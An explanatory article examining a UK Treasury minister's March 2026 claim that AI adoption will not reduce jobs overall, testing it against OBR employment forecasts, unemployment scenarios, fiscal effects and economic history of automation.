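# The UK Treasury's claim that AI adoption will not cost jobs overall (March 2026)

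## What the minister said, and what "overall" can mean

On 17 March 2026 Dan Tomlinson, a junior minister at the UK Treasury, said in a television interview that big shocks to the economy do not bring job losses "overall". He was speaking before a lecture in which Rachel Reeves, then Chancellor of the Exchequer (finance minister), promised that Britain would adopt AI faster than any other G7 country. Many people in Britain already feared that AI would cost jobs, above all for graduates and junior office workers, and Tomlinson was trying to play down that fear.

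The occasion was the Mais lecture, which City St George's hosts every year for an audience from London's financial district. Recent speakers include Rishi Sunak, George Osborne and Mark Carney, according to a Sky News preview published by V2 Radio, *'Deeper' ties to Europe and AI the best ways to boost economic growth* (2026). Reeves had given it once before, in 2024, while in opposition. In *Mais Lecture 2026*, Reeves (2026) named AI and innovation as one of three "big choices" for growth, alongside regional development and closer ties with the EU. The government committed £2.5 billion, most of it for something other than AI adoption. Its news release, *UK will win AI race as Chancellor sets out economic 'big choices'*, lists £500 million for a Sovereign AI Fund to back British AI companies and £2 billion for quantum technology, including up to £1 billion to buy quantum computers.

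Tomlinson has been the MP for Chipping Barnet, in north London, since July 2024. At the time, he was Exchequer Secretary to the Treasury, a post he had held since 1 September 2025. He kept it when Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister, and has also been Minister for Growth since 22 July 2026, according to HM Treasury's *Exchequer Secretary to the Treasury (Minister for Growth)*. Before entering Parliament, he worked for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation, an anti-poverty charity, and the Resolution Foundation, a think tank on living standards, according to Civil Society's *New charity tax minister welcomed after Starmer reshuffles* (2025). Both often publish on work and pay, so he probably knew the labour market statistics better than most ministers.

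### The interview

The fullest published account of what Tomlinson told Sky News is a Press Association report that ran in several outlets, including Nation.Cymru as *Minister plays down job losses as Chancellor prepares to commit to AI* (2026). AJ Bell's *UK Chancellor Rachel Reeves prepares to commit to AI drive* credits the report to Christopher McKeon, the news agency's political correspondent. McKeon opens with the claim that embracing AI will not lead to job losses "overall", but only the last word is a direct quotation from Tomlinson. The full sentences he quotes from Tomlinson are about the past. Tomlinson gave the industrial revolution as an example of the "big shocks" in economic history, and said that these brought "changes in the amount of jobs" or in the kinds of work people do, but "You don't see job losses overall."

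Tomlinson surely wanted viewers to infer the opening line from this, since there is no other reason to bring up the industrial revolution in an interview about AI. Still, a generalisation about history is weaker than a guarantee about AI, and he could fairly say that the guarantee is McKeon's paraphrase. His wording is also a little muddled, because shocks that change the amount of jobs and never reduce it can only increase it. Morning Star's *Reeves banks on AI despite jobs fears* (2026) reported that new technology would change the nature of work but not the amount, which is neater than what he said but not quite the same.

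He gave four reasons. One was that official forecasts showed the total number of jobs rising over the next five years. The latest forecast at the time was in the March edition of the *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026) from the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), the independent body that makes the UK's official economic and fiscal forecasts. The OBR described its central forecast (its estimate of the middle of the range) as lying within "a wide range of possible outcomes". It has since replaced those numbers with a new *Economic and fiscal outlook* (2026), published on 28 October. Another reason was the historical record. The remaining two, which are connected in the interview, concern what happens to people and to money.

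Tomlinson warned against trying to "run away" from new technology, because the benefits would end up "flowing to other countries". He said embracing AI means "more opportunity". If a company "rather than hiring 10 people, can hire six or seven", he argued, the three it no longer needs will have "new opportunities to go to". Taken together, these remarks imply that if Britain adopts AI, the gains will stay in Britain and create openings, which those three people will take. Each of these steps could fail. The gains might go to foreign owners of the technology, or to shareholders who spend little of them in ways that create jobs, or the openings might be in places and trades that do not suit those three. The Morning Star pointed out that Tomlinson did not say where the openings would be.

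His example also describes a large cut in hiring, since a firm that hires six or seven people instead of ten has reduced its recruitment by 30 to 40 per cent. A count of redundancies would miss this because nobody is made redundant. The people who lose out are applicants, many of them young. A week earlier Meg Hillier, the Labour MP who chairs the Treasury Committee, had described much the same thing in the House of Commons. She told the Treasury minister Torsten Bell that businesses were worried about the number of people they would not be employing, and that this "could be a real crisis", according to the exchange reproduced in Westminster Brief's *Youth Unemployment* (2026). Hillier and Tomlinson agreed that firms might hire fewer people, but differed on what would then happen to the applicants turned away.

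### What Reeves said the same day

The Chancellor was more careful. In the passage of her lecture on jobs, Reeves said that people want good jobs that pay well, for themselves and for the next generation, and that "people are worried that technological change might threaten those things". She said her AI strategy aimed to let people share in the prosperity through "new and better jobs" and better public services, and that a new AI Economics Institute would monitor the effects on productivity and work so that the government could act. "There will be bumps in the road", she added. In her written statement to MPs, printed in Hansard's *Written Statements* (2026), she described AI as "creating good jobs that pay well". Neither the passage nor the statement includes a forecast of the total number of jobs, which could fall even if AI creates new and better ones.

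Other ministers were similarly noncommittal. Westminster Brief's *AI Labour Market Changes* reports that in February one told the House of Lords that the government was "planning for all possible outcomes", and a peer replied that it did not seem to have tested a scenario in which AI removes jobs materially faster than the economy creates them. On 30 March a science minister said in a written answer, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, that the government was "preparing for a range of possible futures". The AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Starmer launched in January 2025, also warned that AI would replace some jobs and that "an unknown number will be created", as quoted in Vickers's *Is The UK Jobs Market Ready For AI's 'Transitionary Shocks'?*.

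None of this contradicts Tomlinson outright, because a government can expect a good outcome and still plan for a bad one. But his claim was about the net change in jobs, which is unknown if the number of new jobs is unknown. The government's position under Burnham is narrower still. Andrew Western, a minister at the Department for Work and Pensions, wrote in a November answer that there is "little evidence" of employers replacing workers with AI today, and that the government is monitoring expected trends (UK Parliament, *Employment*, 2026). The "little evidence" claim is about the present and can be checked against data.

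### Jobs lost and jobs overall

Much of the dispute comes from people using "jobs" to mean different quantities. Displacement happens when technology takes over work and particular people lose their jobs, or miss out on jobs a firm would have offered. A technology's net employment effect is the number of jobs it creates minus the number it removes, compared with what would have happened without it. Displacement can be large even when the net effect is small or positive.

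Job losses are also ordinary. In *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market*, the Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, puts UK job losses from all causes at an average of 450,000 a year over the previous decade, in a labour force of 33 million. Employment can grow despite losses on that scale as long as employers create more jobs than they cut. So "AI will destroy jobs" and "AI will not reduce employment" can both be true.

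The official statistics mostly count people. Employment is the number of people in paid work or temporarily away from it, which differs from the number of jobs because some people have more than one; Behavioural Insights reproduces the official wording. Full Fact's *Employment* explains that, under an international definition from 1982, one hour's work a week is enough to count. A person who loses a full-time post and picks up a few shifts therefore stays in the employment figures, and a claim about jobs "overall" doesn't cover the change in their hours or pay.

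The employment level is the number of people in work, so it can rise just because the population grows. The employment rate is the share of the adult population in work. The usual headline rate covers people aged 16 to 64, as in the formula set out by the TUC, the federation of British trade unions. The OBR counts everyone aged 16 and over, so its rate is lower. Bell told MPs that the employment "level" in 2025 was around 75%, but that figure is a rate. He said Britain's rate had been higher in only two peacetime years of the past hundred.

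Not everyone who is out of work counts as unemployed. A person must also have looked for a job in the last four weeks and be able to start within two, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Labour market and unemployment*. The unemployment rate is the number of unemployed people divided by the labour force, which is everyone in work or unemployed. Unemployed people who stop looking are no longer counted in either number, so the rate can stay flat or fall while fewer people work.

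A hypothetical country shows how much these measures can differ. It has 10 million adults, 6 million of whom have one job each. Over five years, AI removes 100,000 jobs and creates 60,000. Population growth and other factors unrelated to AI add another 140,000.

| | Now | In five years, with AI | In five years, without AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 10,000,000 | 10,250,000 | 10,250,000 |
| In work | 6,000,000 | 6,100,000 | 6,140,000 |
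| Employment rate (16 and over) | 60.0% | 59.5% | 59.9% |
| Unemployed | 250,000 | 254,000 | 256,000 |
| Unemployment rate | 4.0% | 4.0% | 4.0% |

A minister in this country can truthfully announce that 100,000 more people are in work and the unemployment rate has not risen, even though AI has reduced the number of jobs by a net 40,000 and a smaller share of adults is working. Unemployment has not changed because some of the people AI displaced have stopped looking for work. If AI created 130,000 jobs instead of 60,000, employment would reach 6,170,000, the employment rate would rise to 60.2%, and AI's net effect would be a gain of 30,000 jobs. AI would still have removed 100,000 jobs, and the people who held them might not be the ones who got the new ones.

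### Four ways to test the claim

Tomlinson did not say which of these quantities he meant. His claim can mean at least four things that evidence could support or contradict.

1. There will be more people in work than there are now. This is the easiest version to satisfy, and in a country with a growing population it may say very little about AI. The invented country passes with 40,000 jobs gone.

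2. The employment rate will be no lower than it is now. This takes out population growth, and the invented country fails. But the rate also moves with illness, the number of students and above all ageing, which the OBR expects to hold down participation in work. A lower rate in 2031 would not by itself show that AI was to blame, and a steady one would not clear it.

3. There will be no fewer jobs than there would have been without AI. This is the plain meaning of McKeon's opening line, because "lead to" is a claim about cause. It is also the hardest to check, since nobody can observe a Britain of 2031 in which AI never arrived. Researchers can compare firms or occupations that are more exposed to AI with others that are less so. That shows whether the exposed ones are falling behind. It does not show the total, because the others may be taking on the people whom the exposed ones turn away.

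4. Unemployment will not settle at a higher rate. This version allows a bad few years, provided they end. Vickers reports that the Tony Blair Institute, in the scenario it thought most likely, put the lag between AI removing jobs and new work making up for them at five years, and in its worst scenario at ten. Carsten Jung of the IPPR, another think tank, told Vickers that the interval could be "quite brutal for some people". Somebody has to decide how long a rise must last before it counts, and ten years is a quarter of a working life.

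Of the four meanings, the third matters most for judging a policy of faster adoption. Tomlinson's point about benefits going abroad does not show that the claim is true in that sense, because he was comparing a Britain that adopts AI with a Britain that refuses while other countries go ahead. Refusal might well be worse, because British firms could lose customers to foreign rivals that use AI and then cut jobs. That would be a good reason to adopt AI even if Britain ended up with fewer jobs than it would have had if the technology did not exist.

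His historical argument bears mainly on the first and fourth versions, since people usually mean by it that employment grew in the end. The hiring example depends on at least the fourth version, because the three applicants have to find work before long. Of his reasons, only the forecasts include numbers, and the figure he took from them, total jobs, can settle only the first version.

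## What the official forecast says about jobs and AI

Tomlinson's "official forecasts" were almost certainly the OBR's. The Press Association report does not name them, but the Treasury bases its budgets on the OBR's forecasts, and the OBR published new ones on 3 March 2026, two weeks before the interview. In July 2025, when an MP asked whether the Treasury had done its own modelling of how AI might affect the public finances, the minister who answered, Emma Reynolds, pointed to the OBR's forecasts and its reports on fiscal risks (Reynolds, 2025, *Economic Situation*).

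In its March outlook, the OBR expected the number of people in work to rise every year, from 34.2 million in 2026 to 35.2 million in 2030. So Tomlinson was right that the official forecast shows a growing total, though it counts people rather than jobs. But the OBR's method makes that total poor evidence about AI.

### How the OBR arrives at the number

The OBR does not add up the jobs AI will create and subtract the ones it will remove. It works down from the population. In March it expected the number of adults to grow from 56.7 million in 2026 to 58.1 million in 2030, mainly through net migration. It then applied a participation rate, which is the share of adults who are either in work or looking for it. Its estimate of the underlying rate slips from 63.5% in 2025 to 63.3% in 2030, because the population is ageing and more people are neither working nor looking. Adults multiplied by participation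 gives the labour force. The last step is to take off the unemployed, who make up 4¾% of the labour force in 2025, 5⅓% at the peak in 2026 and 4.1% by 2030. Everyone left over is in work:

people in work = adults × participation rate × (1 − unemployment rate)

For 2030 this comes to 58.1 million × 63.3% × 95.9%, or about 35.3 million people.

The OBR also combines the last two terms into an employment rate, which is 60.4% in 2026 and 60.7% in 2030. Those rates give about 34.2 million workers out of 56.7 million adults in 2026, and about 35.3 million out of 58.1 million in 2030. The OBR's detailed employment table has 34.2 million and 35.2 million, and the small difference in 2030 is due to rounding. Either way, the gain is about a million people.

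The OBR does not divide that increase of a million by cause, but the split can be estimated from its figures. If the employment rate stayed at 60.4%, 1.4 million extra adults would bring about 850,000 extra workers. The rise in the rate from 60.4% to 60.7% adds only about 170,000. Population growth therefore accounts for over four fifths of the increase, and would add those workers whether AI succeeded or failed.

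The remaining fifth of the gain depends on counting from 2026, when unemployment peaks. In 2025, 34.2 million people were in work, out of an adult population that the OBR had put at 56.2 million in its previous outlook, in November 2025. That is an employment rate of nearly 61%, slightly above the rate the OBR expects for 2030. Measured from 2025, the whole gain comes from growth in the adult population.

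A revision the OBR made in March shows how little its employment total has to do with technology. The OBR cut its November forecast for employment in 2030 by about 200,000 but left its forecast for that year's unemployment rate unchanged. It made the cut because it had lowered its migration forecast, after the Office for National Statistics (ONS) changed its method for counting British people who emigrate and found that many more were leaving than it had thought. A change in the total therefore does not by itself mean that the outlook for jobs in Britain has got better or worse.

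### Where AI comes in

The central forecast accounts for AI through its effect on productivity. The OBR expects growth in total factor productivity, which is how efficiently the economy combines labour and capital, to rise to 0.8% a year by 2030. It attributes this to the fading of past shocks, planning reforms and the adoption of AI. It expects output per hour to grow by about 1% a year once the effect of more capital per worker is included.

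In November 2025 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) estimated that AI would be adding only 0.2 percentage points to annual productivity growth by the end of its five-year forecast, with the effect building gradually as more firms adopt it. It thought AI would raise productivity less over those five years than computers and the internet did before 2008. In the same forecast, the OBR lowered its estimate of medium-term productivity growth from 1.3% to 1.0%, despite the expected boost from AI.

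The OBR explains its reasoning in *Forecasting productivity* (2025), a briefing paper published alongside the November outlook. It also gives two alternatives to its central estimate. In the optimistic one, productivity growth reaches 1.5% a year because AI gives a larger boost and more of the recent weakness proves temporary. In the pessimistic one, growth stays at about 0.5%, close to its average since the financial crisis. The extra half a percentage point in the optimistic case, compared with the central estimate, therefore reflects both causes and is not an estimate of AI's effect alone.

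The OBR did look further ahead when it considered AI separately. It thought AI could add up to 0.8 points to annual productivity growth within ten years, mostly in the second half of that period, according to Bloomberg's *AI May Help Britain’s Economy, But Not Soon Enough for Labour* (2025). This timing is awkward for Tomlinson because if most of AI's effect on productivity comes after 2030, most of its effect on jobs probably will too, and a five-year forecast stops before then.

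Others expect a larger and earlier effect than the OBR does. The UK government's *Assessment of AI capabilities and the impact on the UK labour market* cites estimates from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that AI could add between 0.4 and 1.2 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade. The comparison is loose, because the OBR's 0.2 points is the effect it expects after five years, while the OECD's range covers ten. The government hopes for the fastest AI adoption in the G7, so it presumably wants to beat the OBR's figure. If the productivity gain does exceed that figure, the effect on jobs, positive or negative, is likely to be larger than the OBR has allowed for.

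Even 0.2 points matters for employment. If Britain produced the same output with 0.2% less labour, it would need about 70,000 fewer workers in the first year and another 70,000 fewer in the second. The OBR's central forecast does not include this fall because it assumes that the extra productivity leads to extra output. That may well be right, and the main reason to believe it is the historical record, on which Tomlinson also relied. But the forecast assumes that people whose work AI takes over end up producing something else, which is the point in dispute.

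### The return to 4.1%

The OBR explains the rise and fall in unemployment by the business cycle. In its forecast, the economy produces roughly 0.9% less in 2026 than it sustainably could. Firms facing weak demand hire fewer people, so unemployment rises. Earlier interest rate cuts then help spending recover, and the shortfall closes around the middle of 2029. Unemployment falls to 4.1%, the equilibrium rate that the OBR thinks the economy can sustain. The OBR calls this rate "estimated" in some passages and "assumed" in others, but in both cases it is an input to the forecast, so the forecast cannot be used to confirm it.

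The jobs total therefore cannot be evidence that AI causes no lasting job losses, because it depends on the equilibrium unemployment rate that the forecaster assumes. A forecaster who believed that AI would leave more people permanently out of work would assume a higher rate and forecast fewer jobs. One who left the rate unchanged would publish the same total whether they had studied AI's effects and found no cause for concern or had never considered AI at all.

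Tomlinson could reply that the assumption is itself evidence. The OBR's forecasters are well informed and independent of ministers, and they considered whether technology might be raising unemployment permanently but left that out of their central forecast. This is some reason to think that, as of March, lasting AI unemployment by 2030 was not the most likely outcome. But it is a weak reason, because the OBR said in the same outlook that the effect of AI on the labour market was "not yet clear", and that some evidence suggested part of the recent rise in unemployment was structural, meaning that it would outlast the slump.

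The OBR thought that unemployment was rising mainly because people entering the labour force could not find work while firms were hiring so little. This pattern does not show the underlying cause either, because it fits both a cyclical slump and an economy in which many firms hire six or seven people instead of ten, as in Tomlinson's example.

The OBR has wrongly predicted a return to normal before, though for productivity growth rather than unemployment. After the financial crisis it expected productivity growth to recover much of its former pace, and it has since lowered that forecast several times, including by half a percentage point in November 2017 and 0.3 points in November 2025. In 2025 it concluded that the weakness was more likely to reflect lasting trends than the after-effects of shocks. Unemployment has a better record of recovery, falling from 8.4% after the financial crisis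 to 3.6% in 2022. Assuming that it will return to normal is therefore reasonable for an ordinary slump. Whether AI makes this one different is still an open question, and the past record is little help in answering it because almost all of it dates from before firms had the technology.

### Four other paths for unemployment

The OBR tested its assumption in the same document, in a box on unemployment that sets out four alternatives to the central forecast. Two still assume that the rise in unemployment is temporary and change only how severe it gets. The other two make the rise permanent by lifting the equilibrium unemployment rate from 4.1% to 5.5%.

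| | Unemployment rate | Real GDP, against the central forecast | Borrowing, against the central forecast (average per year) | Underlying debt in 2030-31, against the central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyclical upside | Back to 4.1% by 2027-28 | Higher at first, then the same | £16 billion lower | About 3% of GDP lower |
| Cyclical downside | Peaks at 6.8% in 2026-27, back to 4.1% by 2030-31 | Lower at first, then the same | £20 billion higher | Over 4% of GDP higher |
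| Technological displacement | Equilibrium rate of 5.5% | The same | £9 billion higher | 1.3% of GDP higher |
| Higher labour costs | Equilibrium rate of 5.5% | Lower | £15 billion higher | 3.5% of GDP higher |

In the cyclical upside case, unemployment returns to 4.1% two years earlier than in the central forecast. Employers compete harder for staff, and wages grow by 3.2% a year over the three years from 2026-27, 0.7 percentage points faster than in the central forecast. In the cyclical downside case, there is a recession in which GDP shrinks in 2026-27, wage growth drops to 2%, and workers' share of national income falls temporarily. The economy then recovers and unemployment returns to 4.1%.

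The "higher labour costs" case is about the rising cost of employing people. The government raised employer National Insurance contributions, a payroll tax, in 2025, and the OBR estimates that this added just under 2% to firms' payroll costs. Real wages have also been growing faster than productivity. Firms might respond by permanently employing fewer people. Nothing makes up for the lost workers in this scenario, so GDP is lower too.

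The scenario relevant to Tomlinson's claim is technological displacement, in which new technology does work that people used to do. Firms have more capital for each worker they keep, and those workers produce more. The OBR assumes that this extra output exactly offsets the output lost from people who no longer have jobs, so GDP is the same as in the central forecast. It also assumes that the remaining workers get no extra pay for their higher productivity. National income is therefore unchanged, but the share that goes to workers (the labour share) falls and the share that goes to profits rises.

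The OBR does not say in the box how big this shift is, but its assumptions imply a rough figure. With unemployment at 5.5% instead of 4.1%, about 1.5% fewer people are in work. Each remaining worker must produce about 1.5% more to keep GDP the same, and if pay per worker is unchanged, the wage bill is about 1.5% smaller. Labour income was about 47% of GDP in mid-2025, on the measure in the November outlook. If that share would otherwise hold, roughly 0.7% of GDP, or about £25 billion in 2030-31, moves from pay to profits.

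The scenario does not require very dramatic technology. A gain of 1.5% in output per worker over five years adds 0.3 percentage points a year to productivity growth, which is more than the OBR expects from AI in its central forecast but less than the bottom of the OECD's range. An unemployment rate of 5.5% is also not alarming by British standards. The central forecast has unemployment at 5⅓% in 2026, so the scenario amounts to roughly a bad year's unemployment rate persisting. This is much milder than the fear that AI will put a large part of the workforce out of work.

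The scenario is also limited as evidence against Tomlinson. The OBR chose the 5.5% figure to illustrate what a lasting rise would do to the public finances. It did not derive the figure from a study of AI, and it attached no probability to any of the four cases. Holding GDP fixed also excludes the mechanism Tomlinson was counting on, in which cheaper production makes the country richer and the extra spending creates "new opportunities" for displaced workers. But it excludes a worse case as well. Consumer spending is lower in the scenario because fewer people are earning, so something else, presumably investment or exports, has to rise to keep GDP the same. If nothing did, the job losses would be larger.

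### A rising total in both futures

The scenario is most useful for testing Tomlinson's figure. The OBR published the scenario's unemployment rate but not the number of people in work, which has to be calculated. If unemployment has reached 5.5% by 2030 and participation is 63.3%, as in the central forecast, the labour force is 36.8 million people in both the scenario and the forecast.

| | 2026, central forecast | 2030, central forecast | 2030, technological displacement |
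|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 56.7 million | 58.1 million | 58.1 million |
| Unemployment rate | 5.3% | 4.1% | 5.5% |
| Unemployed | 1.9 million | 1.5 million | 2.0 million |
| In work | 34.2 million | 35.3 million | 34.8 million |
| Employment rate (16 and over) | 60.4% | 60.7% | 59.8% |

In a scenario where technology leaves about half a million more people unemployed in 2030 than in the central forecast, about half a million more people are still in work than in 2026. So the number of people in work would rise, as Tomlinson predicts, whether or not technology had cost jobs.

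Using the OBR's population and participation figures, fewer people would be in work in 2030 than in 2026 only if unemployment rose above about 6.9%. At that rate, more than a million more people would be unemployed than in the central forecast. Any rate between 4.1% and 6.9% is compatible with "total jobs rising", including the rates in the central forecast, the displacement scenario and a case twice as bad as the displacement scenario.

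The OBR notes that higher structural unemployment would probably come with more people giving up on work altogether, but it left this out of its scenarios to keep them simple. If a little over half a million people left the labour force on top of the rise in unemployment, no more people would be in work in 2030 than in 2026 under the displacement scenario, though the unemployment rate would still be 5.5%.

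The employment rate is more informative because it rises in the central forecast but falls in the displacement scenario, from 60.4% to 59.8%. Ageing accounts for part of that fall.

### What displacement would cost the Treasury

The OBR is interested in the effect on the public finances. Britain taxes income from work more heavily than profits, so when income moves from pay to profits the government collects less, even if the country is no poorer. In the displacement scenario, tax receipts are £6 billion a year lower on average. Income tax, National Insurance and VAT bring in less, and higher corporation tax receipts make up only part of the loss. Welfare spending is £3 billion a year higher because more people are unemployed, and interest on the extra debt adds a little more. Altogether, borrowing is £9 billion a year higher.

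In October the OBR expected the government to meet its main budget rule, which requires a surplus on day-to-day spending in 2029-30, with £15 billion to spare. A £9 billion shortfall would use up more than half of that margin.

Still, this scenario costs the least of the three bad ones, because GDP holds up and profits bring in some tax. A temporary recession costs the Treasury more than twice as much over the period, and the same unemployment without the productivity gain costs £15 billion a year instead of £9 billion. Half a million more people without work are therefore a moderate problem for the public finances, which is one reason not to judge the scenario by its borrowing figure. The recession also ends within the five years, while displacement at 5.5% continues.

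In its November productivity scenarios, the OBR expects borrowing to be about £50 billion lower in 2030-31 if productivity growth reaches 1.5% a year, partly thanks to AI. In the displacement scenario, technology also raises productivity above the central forecast, but borrowing goes up. The difference is whether the country uses the technology to produce more with the same number of people or to produce the same amount with fewer. The Treasury has a large financial stake in the first outcome, but speeding up adoption does not guarantee it, since faster adoption could lead to either.

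The OBR (2026) returned to the subject in its July report on long-term fiscal risks, which has a separate box on the potential impact of AI on the labour share and tax receipts. The same worry about a shrinking tax base motivates proposals to tax AI.

### What changed in October

By the time the OBR published its next outlook, on 28 October 2026, conflict in the Middle East had pushed up energy prices and interest rates. The OBR now expected the economy to grow by 1% in 2027, half a percentage point less than it had forecast in March, and real earnings not to grow in 2027 or 2028. The outlook for jobs changed much less. The OBR expected unemployment to peak just above 5% in the second quarter of 2027, a year later and slightly lower than in the March forecast. It then expected unemployment to fall more slowly than it had forecast in March, reaching 4.3% in 2030 on its way to an unchanged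 equilibrium rate of 4.1%.

Population growth still supplies most of the extra workers. The OBR expects 58.4 million adults in 2031, up from 56.8 million in 2026. It again cut its forecast for net migration, by about 70,000 a year, but higher-than-expected population data offset part of the cut. Its participation forecast is unchanged since March. Combined with the OBR's underlying participation rates, these figures imply about 34.3 million people in work in 2026. The total in 2031 would be about 35.4 million if unemployment is back at 4.1%, or about 34.9 million if it is 5.5%, so employment would again rise in both cases.

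The OBR also kept its estimate that AI will add 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth by the medium term, and called the scale and timing "highly uncertain". In an ONS survey in September 2026, 30% of businesses said they used at least one type of AI, twice the share two years earlier.

In October, the OBR looked for the first time for signs of AI in each sector's productivity figures. It reasoned that productivity growth would speed up first in the industries that produce AI and later in those that use it. In line with this, output per worker grew by 7.6% a year in information and communication and by 3.7% in professional, scientific and technical services between the end of 2024 and the middle of 2026, both faster than before the pandemic. But it also grew by 3.2% a year in hotels and restaurants, which the OBR thinks AI has probably affected less so far, and by only 0.3%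 in finance and insurance, down from 2.5% before the pandemic. The OBR warned that such figures are volatile over short periods and drew no firm conclusion.

Even a clearer pattern would not have settled the jobs question, because output per worker rises both when the same staff produce more and when fewer staff produce the same amount. An effect of 0.2 percentage points a year is also hard to detect in data that can later be revised by more than that. In September the ONS published a new method for measuring hours worked, which accounts better for annual leave. It raised estimated growth in output per hour between 2010 and 2024 from 0.4% to 1.0% a year, a revision three times as large as the effect the OBR expects from AI.

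The OBR described falling vacancies and a falling number of employees on company payrolls. The main unemployment rate had dropped to 4.9% in the spring, but the OBR did not take this as a sign of recovery, since other indicators still showed weak demand for workers. The factors it expected to hold down employment included the Employment Rights Act, the rise in employer National Insurance and increases in the minimum wage, but not AI. Its summary of risks mentioned AI under productivity, as a possible "significant positive effect". On unemployment risks, the OBR repeated the results of the two cyclical scenarios from March and, as in the March summary, left out technological displacement.

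After the sector figures, the OBR wrote that it would monitor the emerging evidence on AI and "how to reflect it in our forecasts for productivity and employment". This goes further than anything in the March outlook, where the central forecast accounted for AI only in productivity. The OBR has not yet changed its employment forecast because of AI, but it now treats this as something it might have to do.

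Other forecasters expect higher unemployment than the OBR. Those the Treasury surveyed in August gave an average rate of 4.9% for 2030, against the OBR's 4.3%, a difference of about 220,000 people. The Bank of England expected 5.2% in 2028, against the OBR's 4.9%. The OBR attributed the gap to different assumptions about the equilibrium rate. The other forecasters may not have had AI in mind, because higher labour costs or a poor match between workers and vacancies would also justify a higher rate. But the OBR's assumption of 4.1% is contested and on the optimistic side. If the outside average proves right, about 34.9 million people will be in work in 2030, still more than in 2026.

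## Whether the industrial revolution supports the claim

Tomlinson's appeal to history is a better argument than the one he took from the forecast. For about 250 years machines have taken over work such as spinning, weaving, threshing, connecting telephone calls and adding up ledgers. People have repeatedly predicted that this would leave much of the population permanently without work, and so far they have been wrong. Britain during the industrial revolution is an impressive case because its population was growing so fast. *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) puts the growth at 1.13% a year between 1770 and 1820, about three times the earlier rate and enough to increase the population by about 75% over the fifty years. Crafts, an economic historian, estimates that in the older economy such growth would have cut real wages by about a quarter. Instead they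 rose by about 12%. That would have been very unlikely in a country running out of work, and anyone who expects AI to be different has to explain why the same prediction failed before.

Other public figures have also compared AI to earlier technologies. Lord Leong, speaking for the government in the House of Lords in February, said that AI would reshape work "like all technologies", according to Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2026). Liz Kendall, technology secretary when Tomlinson gave his interview, referred in *Liz Kendall's speech at AI Adoption Summit* to general-purpose technologies (those, like steam power, that most industries end up using) "from the industrial revolution onwards". She was discussing which countries gain most from them, not jobs. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, thinks AI is probably the next general-purpose technology, but in *Can AI make cutlery?*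 (2026) he warned that past experience suggests slow gains and uncertain effects on employment.

### How machines that remove work also create it

In *Automation and New Tasks* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo offer an explanation of why employment recovered. They treat production as a set of tasks, each of which a firm can give to people or to machines. In what they call the displacement effect, a machine takes over a task, so firms need fewer people to produce the same amount and spend a smaller share of what they earn on wages.

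Automation also raises demand for workers in several ways. The product gets cheaper, so customers buy more of it or spend what they save on something else. Owners and the remaining workers may earn more and spend that too. Firms invest in the new machines, which people have to build, install and repair. New tasks also appear that people do better than machines, and Acemoglu and Restrepo call the resulting rise in demand for workers the reinstatement effect. Of these effects, only reinstatement directly restores labour's share of income, because it gives people a larger part of the production process.

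Whether workers gain on balance depends on how much an industry's income grows and how far labour's share of it falls, because total pay is income multiplied by that share. Suppose automation cuts labour's share from 60% to 57%. If the industry's income grows by 10% as a result, total pay still rises by 4.5%. If income grows by only 3%, total pay falls by about 2%. A machine that is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces can therefore harm workers more than a much cheaper one, since it displaces just as many of them and leaves less extra income to spend.

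Acemoglu and Restrepo used US industry data to estimate how these effects had changed. They attributed slower employment growth over the previous three decades to faster displacement, especially in manufacturing, and to weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. The forces Tomlinson was relying on had therefore already weakened in the United States before firms had today's AI systems.

The best evidence that new tasks appear at all comes from *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024). US Census Bureau staff keep an index of about 30,000 job titles, which they update each decade as people write new ones on their census forms. *New Frontiers* compares successive editions to find titles that appeared for the first time, such as "Technician, fingernail" in 2000 and "Solar photovoltaic electrician" in 2018. It estimates that most Americans now work in specialities introduced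 since 1940. David Autor, an MIT economist, put the share at about six in ten in MIT News' *Most work is new work, US census data shows*.

To find out where the new titles came from, Autor and his co-authors compared the text of US patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with descriptions of occupations. They counted a patent as automation if it resembled the tasks that workers performed, such as an automatic mail-processing machine that matched the work of mail handlers. Patents that resembled what an occupation produced counted as augmentation, meaning that they made the output better or more varied. One example was a method of strengthening fingernails, which improved what manicurists could offer. New job titles tended to appear in occupations where inventors had improved the output. Automation patents did not lead to new titles, and they reduced employment in the occupations they affected.

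Technology has produced a great deal of new work, but much of it came from different inventions than the ones that removed the old work. A country could therefore adopt many technologies that replace workers and few that create new work. Autor and colleagues found that automation had reduced demand for workers more strongly since 1980 than in the previous forty years, while augmentation had not increased demand any more strongly than before. They tentatively concluded that automation "may be pulling ahead in this race".

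The six-in-ten figure is also uncertain because researchers had no direct count of the people in new jobs. They estimated it from job titles, assuming, for example, that if 5% of the titles in an occupation were new, 5% of its workers held them. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) instead used what people had written on their survey forms. They found that 18.3% of US workers in 2011–2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970, compared with about one in three under the older method. They consider their count conservative. Nobody has made the same count for jobs introduced since 1940, but it would presumably lower the six-in-ten figure too.

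Only about a third of this newer work is linked to technology. Much of the rest, such as drama therapy and conference planning, reflects changes in taste, income and population. That leaves about 6% of American workers in technology-linked jobs that did not exist in 1970, which is still a lot of people but far fewer than six in ten. Young, highly educated and urban workers are also the most likely to hold new jobs of any kind, while older clerks in small towns, who may well be the people machines displace, are among the least likely.

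### Sixty years of slow wages

People can also stay in work throughout a technological upheaval and gain very little from it. Friedrich Engels described English factory workers in this position in 1845, and the economic historian Robert Allen named the period after him in *Engels' pause* (2009). Allen calculated that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while the average real wage rose by only 12%. Over the next sixty years, real wages grew faster than output per worker, rising by 123% compared with 90%.

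Allen attributes the pause in wage growth to a shortage of the capital that the new technology required. Factories needed machines and buildings, so the return on owning them roughly doubled, from near 10% a year in the late eighteenth century to over 20% by the middle of the nineteenth. The owners saved much of their profit and invested it. Eventually the stock of machinery caught up with what the technology required, and wages began to rise along with output. On this account, the pause was part of how industrialisation worked.

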